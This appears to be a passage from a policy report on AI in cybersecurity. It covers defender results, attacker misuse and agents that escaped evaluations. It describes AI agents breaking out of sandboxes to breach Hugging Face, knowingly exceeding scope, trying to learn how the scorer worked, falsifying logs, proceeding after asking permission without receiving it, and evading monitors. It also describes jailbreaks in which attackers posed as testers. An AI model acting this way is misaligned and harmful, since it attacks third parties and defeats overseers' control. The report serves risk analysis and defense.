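It is too early to say how much safer these findings have made anyone. OpenAI didn't name the products, and in August it was still working with partners and open-source developers to disclose and fix the flaws. The kernel's maintainers may also judge many of the 400 less serious than OpenAI did, as curl's maintainers did with Anthropic's reports. And because OpenAI ran this research itself, the results are better evidence of what experts can do with the model than of what an average Daybreak customer has achieved.

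### Penetration tests and red teams

Evidence is scarcest for the defenders whose work most resembles an attack. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it expected partners to use Mythos Preview for penetration testing as well as for finding flaws. Its May update counts vulnerabilities and patches but gives no results from tests of partners' networks. The update also reports that the testing company XBOW found Mythos Preview a significant improvement on a benchmark of web exploits, but the benchmark measures skill rather than results on clients' systems.

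XBOW's Chrome exploit chain from the summer is better evidence that offensive work can help defenders, because Google paid for the report. The SpecterOps executive who praised GPT-5.6-Cyber was also describing vulnerability research. Neither case shows whether a model made testing an organization's defenses more thorough or cheaper.

None of these results involves malware that a red team wrote to test a client's defenses, or a real engagement in which an agent attacked a client's network largely by itself. In the closest Glasswing example, which was purely defensive, a bank used Mythos Preview to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account and made deceptive phone calls.

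These tasks may be valuable despite the lack of evidence. Clients rarely let testers publish how they got in. A red team's success is hard to count, because the most useful result may be that the client's staff noticed the intruder on the second day rather than the tenth. Red Team Access began only in October, so testing firms have had little time to use it. Still, developers have much less evidence to justify unlocking implants or autonomous intrusions than to justify unlocking discovery.

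Testing firms could supply some of this evidence without identifying their clients. They could run comparable engagements with and without the model and record how many routes into the network they found, how many of their actions the client detected, and how much the work cost. Results on malware development would be particularly useful, because a red team that already has good commercial tools may gain little from a model that writes its implants.

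### Output-only access

A developer can deliver some defensive results without giving anyone an offensive tool. With output-only access, users receive a finished product, such as a patch, but cannot prompt the model that produced it. Anthropic argued in August that risk is greatest when users can steer a model directly, and much lower when they can receive only a specific kind of result.

Anthropic applies this in two ways. Since August, Claude Security has let Enterprise customers scan their code with Mythos 5. For each flaw, they get its type, ratings of its severity and of the model's confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. To work on a fix interactively, they must use whichever model they already have access to. Anthropic's partners are also building Mythos 5 into their own security products. A product for repairing software, for example, might return a list of patches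 without letting users ask for an exploit.

This arrangement suits the work that has produced most of the results. It also sends findings to people who can act on them, since a company that scans its own code doesn't need to wait for a volunteer to read a report. In the break-even model, it removes much of an abuser's uplift while keeping most of the benefit for anyone who mainly needs to find and fix flaws.

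Attackers still get some uplift, because a description of a flaw is useful to them too. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*, each finding includes the flaw's likely impact and how to reproduce it. Those details may give an attacker much of what they need for a proof of concept. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but a dishonest customer could submit a copy of open-source software that thousands of other organizations run. That customer would still have to write the exploit without the model's help.

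The larger limitation is what a scanner can examine. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a product that can examine only the code repository it is given, so it can't try a reused password, find a forgotten server or follow an intruder's path from one office computer to the next. Many intrusions depend on these weaknesses.

A list of patches cannot show whether a security team would notice an attack or how quickly it would respond. Testing that requires a red team that behaves like an intruder.

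An organization can get that kind of test without prompting a model itself by hiring a firm that has the necessary access and delivers a finished report. For the client, this is much like output-only access. But the firm's testers still need a model that will write exploits and adapt them during the test, so hiring a firm reduces the number of people who need offensive capabilities without eliminating the need.

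## What attackers have used AI for

Among the attackers Anthropic has caught, the most common use of AI is writing malware. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account did to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Of these accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files or code. More than half used it to collect data from compromised machines, and more than half used it to disable security tools. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network (lateral movement).

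In the second half of the year, attackers asked less often for new tools and more often for help inside a victim's network. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%, though Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the increase.

These percentages cover only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in detail, so they don't represent attackers in general. Some misuse is also easier to notice. A request for malware stands out, but a request to list a company's finance staff could come from a salesperson. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) finds that attackers, like other users, most often use AI for research and troubleshooting. Reconnaissance is therefore probably more common than Anthropic's bans suggest.

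Attackers have also repeatedly used AI to steal credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud systems and ran AI agents from there. In less than six hours, the attacker used AI to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials belonging to others.

### Malware that agents rebuild

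A suspected Russian espionage group used AI agents to help its malware evade detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, calls the group GTG-20006. The group attacked Ukrainian and European government bodies and companies that make drone parts. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the malware, and when one did, they modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

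Defenders normally gain time when they detect a tool, because the attacker has to replace it. Agents make replacing it easy. Astra succeeded about half the time in Irregular's evasion tests, and even that rate could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying against a copy of the security product. Anthropic doesn't report how long the rebuilt malware stayed hidden, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

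### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organizations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to the Chinese state and calls the group GTG-1002. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

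People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and which data to take. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

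Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. The deception worked until their sustained activity exposed them. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, some of them at major technology companies and government agencies. The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source testing tools. Claude also produced invented results, including passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its output.

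Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. This figure is the most disputable in its account. Counting activity inflates AI's share, because a scan may take thousands of requests and an approval only one. The human operators made fewer decisions, but the intrusions would have stopped before exploitation without their approval. Outsiders can also check little of the account, because the report contains no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records.

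In September 2026, Help Net Security quoted Google's researchers as saying that they had "not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, since people approved the main steps in GTG-1002, but it suggests that the campaign was less different from earlier attacks than one might conclude from the 80–90% figure.

### Extortion with stolen data

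Criminals had used Claude for extortion before GTG-1002. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code for almost every part of their extortion attacks. Claude chose which data to steal, studied victims' finances to set the ransoms, and wrote the ransom notes.

Anthropic describes in more detail several operators it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same operator copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing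 nearly all the work.

The operators set general goals, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let Claude explore the network and write the necessary programs. Anthropic says the operators often didn't understand the systems they had entered. At a technology provider, they stole over a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to force the company to pay. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group and contacted victims and authorities, but it doesn't report whether anyone paid.

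The operators claimed that they could control electric-vehicle chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but criminals have reason to exaggerate such claims. There is better evidence for the thefts. Because the attackers threatened to publish data, a block on writing ransomware would not have stopped these attacks.

### New exploits in real attacks

The best-documented AI-assisted exploit of 2026 comes from a lone French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029. In the spring, this person attacked European political parties, media organizations, think tanks and their software providers. Claude helped write and debug the exploit, which used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit gave the attacker an administrator's account without a valid password on at least four victims' sites.

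The attacker chose the targets and directed AI agents that did reconnaissance, reviewed code and checked each other's findings. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 targets, some by other routes. The stolen data included records of party donors and members and applications from students, some of them children. The attacker then built a dark-web site where anyone could search for people linked to the targeted political movement.

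Anthropic could see the attacker developing the exploit in conversations with Claude, which is strong evidence that AI helped write it. Anthropic credits Claude only with developing and debugging the exploit, so it is less clear whether Claude also found the flaw. Outsiders can't easily confirm that the flaw was new, because Anthropic gives no catalogue number for it.

A better-known case has weaker evidence of harm. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular tool for administering computers, though the attacker still needed a valid password. Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that AI was involved because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker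 evidence that it found the flaw.

Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, and Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit* adds that Google also thought they were unlikely to have used Claude Mythos. The criminals planned to attack many organizations at once. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that their own errors probably interfered with the plan and that the vendor has since patched the flaw. Google has not confirmed any victims.

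Attackers are also stockpiling exploits. A Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, had Claude continuously examine network devices and security products, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in the network devices in one month. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a security product. Two of its operators were undergraduates. The group used models that Anthropic offered to the public, so withholding the strongest models doesn't entirely prevent attackers from using AI for zero-day research.

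### Known flaws and fast patches

In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says attackers using AI mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed, but faster and on a larger scale. Google's explanation, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, is that when a flaw has a patch, a model can work from the changed code, release notes and published research, while a search for a zero-day has to cover much more.

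In November 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities with no human involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. The system examined newly released patches for web applications, then wrote and launched exploits for the flaws they fixed. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The stolen data may not have come from the AI's exploits, because a note in the settings described the system as a "pilot" and the server also held conventional attack tools.

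Flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, show how little time defenders may have. OKdiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that researchers used AI to write working exploits for them within a day. Four days later, an attacker, probably also using AI, hit hundreds of organizations.

Some AI-written exploits fail. After patches for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared in October, people posted hundreds of proofs of concept that didn't work, and security teams had to check them. Zero-day counts are also hard to interpret. According to Google, attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, before a jump to 22 in August. One month doesn't establish a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the exploits involved AI.

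### Whether the bans match the misuse

The table compares the recurring tasks with two sets of Anthropic's rules: the July categories for the public model Fable 5 and the October list of activities the company bans for all verified users.

| Task | Where it appears | Fable 5, July | Verified users, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware development | 67% of the banned accounts | Prohibited | Not listed |
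| Defense evasion | 84% of the banned accounts | Prohibited | Not listed |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% of the banned accounts | Blocked as high-risk dual use | Not listed |
| Data theft | GTG-1002, ShinyHunters and GTG-50029 | Prohibited | Not listed |

The July bans fit the evidence well. The match is partly circular, because Anthropic looks for accounts that break its rules, but the espionage and extortion cases also support the bans. Blocking automatic exploit generation on the public model also makes sense given exploit_agent.

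The October list fits less well because it leaves quiet data theft to the general usage policy. GTG-1002 would not clearly have matched any entry, since its operators demanded no money and claimed to be defending their clients. ShinyHunters would have matched one only at the extortion stage, after taking the data.

Restoring the July bans for everyone would not solve the problem either, because it would block penetration testers along with attackers. Guru and colleagues found that accounts using Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 overall. The score includes Anthropic's judgment of the harm, so it is not an independent measure. Still, the difference suggests that the most dangerous attackers use AI for hands-on work inside networks, which is also what penetration testers need it for.

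### Attackers who look like testers

Attackers already pretend to be security professionals. GTG-1002 did this, and so did a group that Google calls UNC2814, which told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor while it looked for flaws in routers. An identity check would defeat this kind of pretense, which takes only a sentence in a prompt.

Vetting would be less effective against people with real security experience. One of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive role at another. One ShinyHunters operator claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the operator had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the operator had the kind of reporting record that can help an individual qualify for Defense Access.

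A bounty shows that someone can find flaws and sometimes reports them, but developers shouldn't treat it as proof of honesty, because it doesn't show what else that person does with their skills. References from past clients or employers could give developers better evidence, though requiring them would make it harder for newcomers and hobbyists to qualify. Reporting records are still useful for excluding people who know nothing about security.

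### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Someone who steals a verified account doesn't need to pass any check. ShinyHunters operators used one victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, and GTG-50029 worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. The victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. If the victim is a verified security firm, the thief also gets the abilities the developer unlocked for that firm, and attacks on other companies may look like the firm's normal work.

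Anthropic's seven-day limit on keys would have interrupted a theft that lasted three weeks, but it would not have stopped a ShinyHunters intrusion that went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Replacing keys does little if the thief controls the computer where the owner uses them. In one scheme, criminals offered cheap access to AI models and installed software on customers' machines that kept collecting new login sessions after the old ones expired. A firm can limit the damage by assigning verified access only to the projects that need it.

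There is a market for stolen access. Help Net Security reports that thieves have run up more than $100,000 in AI charges on a victim's account in a single day. Some attackers want restricted models in particular. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys from an AI vendor and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The criminal was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and more than a dozen attempts failed.

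A dishonest employee at a vetted firm is harder to detect than someone using a stolen account, because the employee has a real identity, an approved device and a plausible reason for asking about exploits. An employee who tests a client's systems during the day and attacks another company at night may send similar requests for both. The developer can't tell these requests apart without knowing which systems the firm has permission to test. If employees share logins, even the firm may not know who sent a request.

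Anthropic says attackers have tried to reach restricted models through trusted access programs, but its September report describes no confirmed abuse of a verified account. Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This is limited evidence about the current tiers, because the report covers cases only up to August and Red Team Access began in October. Anthropic also doesn't say whether any of the Opus or Sonnet accounts in its cases had verified access.

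### The limits of threat reports

A developer can watch only its own users. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 asked of Claude but not what the group did with other models. Google sees more victims because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates intrusions, but it may have to infer whether AI was involved from leftover code alone. Evidence from outside the AI companies is therefore valuable. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source framework for AI-run penetration tests, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others since at least August. Kaspersky found a similar tool in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. These findings help confirm that the attacks are real, but they don't show how much harm the same people would have done by other means.

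Developers also choose what to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. Developers are unlikely to write a case study about a failed attack that used AI for an hour. Companies that sell security products have a commercial reason to emphasize the threat, and Google presents its own models as part of the solution. Readers therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often AI makes an attack succeed, though the cases themselves may be accurate.

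Attackers who are caught using AI may not be typical of all attackers who use it. Google says the open-source attack frameworks favor speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to detect. A careful group that uses AI only to write a few tools may leave no sign of AI use in a developer's records or on a victim's machine.

Developers know least about attacks that use open-weight models, because they can't see what happens on a private computer. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt vor autonomen KI-Angriffen* describes a China-linked group that ran open-weight models in its victims' cloud systems to get around the blocks on commercial services. The exploit_agent system used both local and commercial models. If stricter blocks lead more attackers to run models themselves, Anthropic could ban fewer accounts each year while the number of AI-assisted attacks stayed the same or grew.

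## Autonomous agents and live targets

An honest user with permission is unlikely to harm a stranger by finding a flaw or writing a proof of concept, provided they keep the results safe. But checking who the user is does not stop an autonomous agent from leaving the systems the user named and breaking into someone else's. The user may not know this has happened until the victim complains.

The break-even model left out this risk because it counted only the harm that abusers do. Suppose an honest user's agent has a chance *q* of breaking into the wrong system, and each accident does harm *k*. Even if vetting excluded every abuser, unlocking the task would pay only while:

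*q* < *b* / *k*

Suppose, using invented numbers again, that each honest user gains a benefit of 1 and an accident does harm of 200, a tenth as much as a deliberate attack. The harm would then outweigh the benefit if more than one honest user in 200 had an accident. If each user ran agents 100 times, that limit would be about one accident in 20,000 runs. In the 2026 tests, agents left their assigned scope far more often than that, although the testers had switched off some safeguards and many of the attempts did no damage.

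### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, to test an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had switched off its production classifiers so they wouldn't hide what the models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

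According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents used a previously unknown flaw in that service to reach the public internet on 8 July. They reasoned that Hugging Face might host material about their tasks. They found Hugging Face users' working login credentials openly visible online and combined these with flaws in the platform to get inside between 11 and 13 July.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one server, obtained internal credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal was running, and used another company's customer account to store files.

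Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July, after other agents had taken control of part of its research systems and set off an alert. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored.

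Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's intent may matter to a prosecutor, but Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace its credentials either way.

### The warnings before the breach

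OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other on the package service, and an internal team saw both the notes and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

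More alerts alone would not have been enough, because the people who received alerts let the work continue. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when monitoring detects serious misbehavior, and they must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The two limits add up to an hour, much less than the 13 hours in which the agents spread through Hugging Face.

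OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but an attack is easier to detect in old records when investigators already know what happened.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two worked for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and the third was on contract to it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran Sol.

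The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand still took part. An early account in Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Both descriptions can be right, because an agent can avoid needless damage and still knowingly enter a system without permission.

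OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but assumed the scorer would reject answers obtained in a forbidden way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never installed that check.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Penetration testers can face the same situation when a well-defended client offers no way in within the agreed limits. The right result is then a report that the attack failed. An agent that treats failure as unacceptable may instead look for a supplier or neighbor of the client to attack.

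OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove confidential material, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They had six days on site and relied heavily on Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records. They found errors in its work and expect that others remain.

### Test environments connected by mistake

The agents at OpenAI broke through barriers, but a setup mistake can lead to an intrusion even when a model has no barrier to break through. OpenAI (2026) describes an evaluation at Irregular, the security company that later assessed Astra. Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In one exercise, the fictional target's name matched a real website's address, so a model broke into the real site and used credentials it found there.

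This model apparently believed it was following its instructions. Training it to respect its scope wouldn't have helped, because the scope pointed to a stranger's website. Clearer instructions might not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they already knew they were going too far. A network that blocks connections to unapproved systems would guard against both failures, provided the agents couldn't break through it.

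Anthropic had similar accidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Irregular has also told OpenAI of related incidents with other developers' models in its test environment. The details of similar cases at Meta and Google are less clear, including whether they had the same cause.

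### AISI's 122 runs

In late July, AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits. They didn't specify what agents were allowed to do on the open internet, according to Pinsent Masons' summary of AISI's technical report.

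AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run, out of 35.

These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models because the runs affected each other. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and later agents used some of the accounts and public messages it left behind. Sol's run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

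In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent files and messages to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

Faulty instructions led some agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because others went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed. AISI is uncertain how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

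The unsanctioned activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI noticed it only when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, then stopped every run within an hour. The institute now plans to watch such evaluations as they run, justify each use of the internet and check beforehand that each task has a permitted solution.

### Why two tests rank the models differently

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and a chance to go beyond its authorized target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. The company concluded that Astra is much better at staying within scope.

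In AISI's September results, the same two models rank in the opposite order. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The Next Web, which reported the figures, describes these as supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

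Both results can be accurate because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's test counts how often a model goes beyond its target, while AISI's counts completed attacks, which also require skill. Suppose one model attempts a forbidden attack in 40% of runs and completes one attempt in six, while another attempts it in 32% and completes nine in ten. The first would complete the attack in about 7% of runs and the second in about 29%, even though the second attempts it less often. These attempt rates are invented, but Astra's greater skill could produce a similar gap.

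OpenAI has said it is adding targeted training against each kind of misbehavior it found after the July intrusion. Its models are therefore likely to do best on tests modeled on that intrusion, and less familiar temptations may lead to misbehavior that the training missed. A score of zero also wouldn't show that a model never misbehaves, because even 300 runs without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%.

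Instructions can also change the result. The software vendor MindStudio reports that in simulated cybersecurity challenges, Astra took unauthorized actions in 60 of 499 runs in one configuration and 2 of 500 in another. The higher rate seems to come from runs where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope. If so, a precise scope may prevent many accidents, but even a rate of 1 in 250 would matter to a firm that runs agents every day.

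Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. The publication Transformer quotes AISI's caveat that Astra often considered this possibility, which might mean it would hold back in real life. But AISI also notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking real actions outside their scope, so an agent's belief that its surroundings are simulated is not a safeguard.

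The AISI result is the more useful warning for a developer deciding on live access, because it shows that Astra can carry out a serious unrequested attack when its classifiers are off, and a vetted tester needs some of those classifiers relaxed. OpenAI's result is good evidence of progress on one known failure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Ordinary coding gives an agent fewer reasons to attack anyone, so this is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in penetration tests.

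### Conditions for live testing

The incidents suggest five conditions a developer could impose before letting an agent attack a real system: proof of ownership, an enforced list of targets, human approval for irreversible actions, reliable logs, and a way to stop the agent.

Requiring proof of ownership would prevent some honest mistakes as well as fraud. A site's owner can prove control by publishing a code on the site that the AI developer supplies. Irregular could not have done this for the real website that its fictional target happened to match, so the check would have exposed the error. But a client may own its data and programs and rent the servers, and its permission doesn't extend to the cloud provider or the provider's other customers.

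The list of targets has to be enforced outside the agent, by a network that blocks everything else. The list should also cover credentials, because a password found on a client's computer may open an account at a supplier. As the shared package service at OpenAI shows, an agent with no direct route to the internet can get around such a barrier by taking over another program that has one.

Human approval works only for a small number of decisions. Nobody could have reviewed, one by one, the more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face reconstructed. A person can reasonably approve steps such as deleting data, changing a running system, using newly found credentials or contacting someone. The agent must also be technically unable to take these steps without approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra sometimes asked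 for permission and then continued without receiving it.

Logs let the owner find out what happened and repair the damage, but agents may tamper with them. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, apparently to test whether they could fool the automatic scorer. Logs should therefore be kept where the agent can't change them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, Jungco also recommends tamper-resistant logs, along with minimal permissions and an immediate shutdown process.

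Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can give earlier warning than logging its actions, but OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Any system that can halt an agent should therefore respond to the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, and a named person should have the authority and duty to use that system.

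The vetted tiers require only part of this.

| Condition | Daybreak | Red Team Access |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of ownership | Users attest that their work is authorized | The organization confirms that someone with authority approves each test |
| Enforced target list | Recommended | Not listed, but organizations attest that they control outbound traffic |
| Human approval of irreversible actions | Oversight recommended for riskier work, automated review encouraged | Not listed |
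| Reliable logs | OpenAI monitors use, with no stated rule on customers' own logs | Anthropic retains data by default, with no stated rule on customers' own logs |
| A way to stop | OpenAI's monitoring can interrupt Astra's tasks | Real-time blocks on some harmful actions, and Anthropic can withdraw access |

OpenAI and Anthropic vet users strictly but are much less strict about controlling agents. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from their own behavior as well as from misuse, but it recommended sandboxes, defined scopes and human oversight rather than requiring them. Anthropic requires organizations to control outbound traffic, and these controls could limit an agent to approved targets if an organization applied them to every test. A general promise to control traffic doesn't show that a given agent can reach only the client it is meant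 to test.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its ordinary products would have flagged the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its coding tool could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of their earlier level. Automated review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case it checked. But Daybreak Red relaxes the screening and left automated review optional in August, so its customers may not have all of this protection. The safeguards that best contained the agent in those experiments should be compulsory for live work.

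### Real systems and copies

A developer could avoid most of these problems by allowing agents to attack only test ranges and copies of live systems. An owner can disconnect a copy from everything else, and a crash there interrupts nobody's work. A copy is usually enough to confirm an exploit or measure what a model can do.

Copies leave out faults that their builders don't know about, and they can fall behind the real system. In its report on the July intrusion, OpenAI notes that production systems change quickly, and that human error or several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can create gaps. It therefore urges organizations to have their own AI agents test production systems continuously. A copy may also lack real users' data. The agents in July used login credentials they had found in a public dataset on Hugging Face, and a copy that reproduced only the company's software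 would not have contained them.

Yet in August OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to keep security agents away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. The two recommendations are compatible if live testing is an exception for teams that can contain an agent and respond to it at any hour. Many organizations can't do that. A small hospital may have no copy of its network to test, but it would also struggle to recover if an agent shut down the real one.

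Test ranges should also be trusted less than they usually are. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, into the website in Irregular's test, and into the three organizations in Anthropic's case all started in evaluations, and nobody had asked them to test a live system. A range needs the same enforced limits on what an agent can reach as a live test. A range's advantage is that its owner can block every outside connection, while a live test must leave a path to at least one real system, and often to others connected to it.

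Testers can get some of the benefit of live testing with less of the risk by having an agent rehearse an attack on a copy of the network, then repeating the important steps on the real one themselves. The agent can also look for weaknesses in the live system without being able to change anything, while a tester decides which ones to exploit. Both methods are slower than letting the agent run freely, and neither shows how defenders would cope with an attacker working at machine speed. An organization that needs to test this could first let the agent attack a small part of its own network, with staff watching throughout and tested backups ready, and extend the agent's reach only after it has stayed within those limits.
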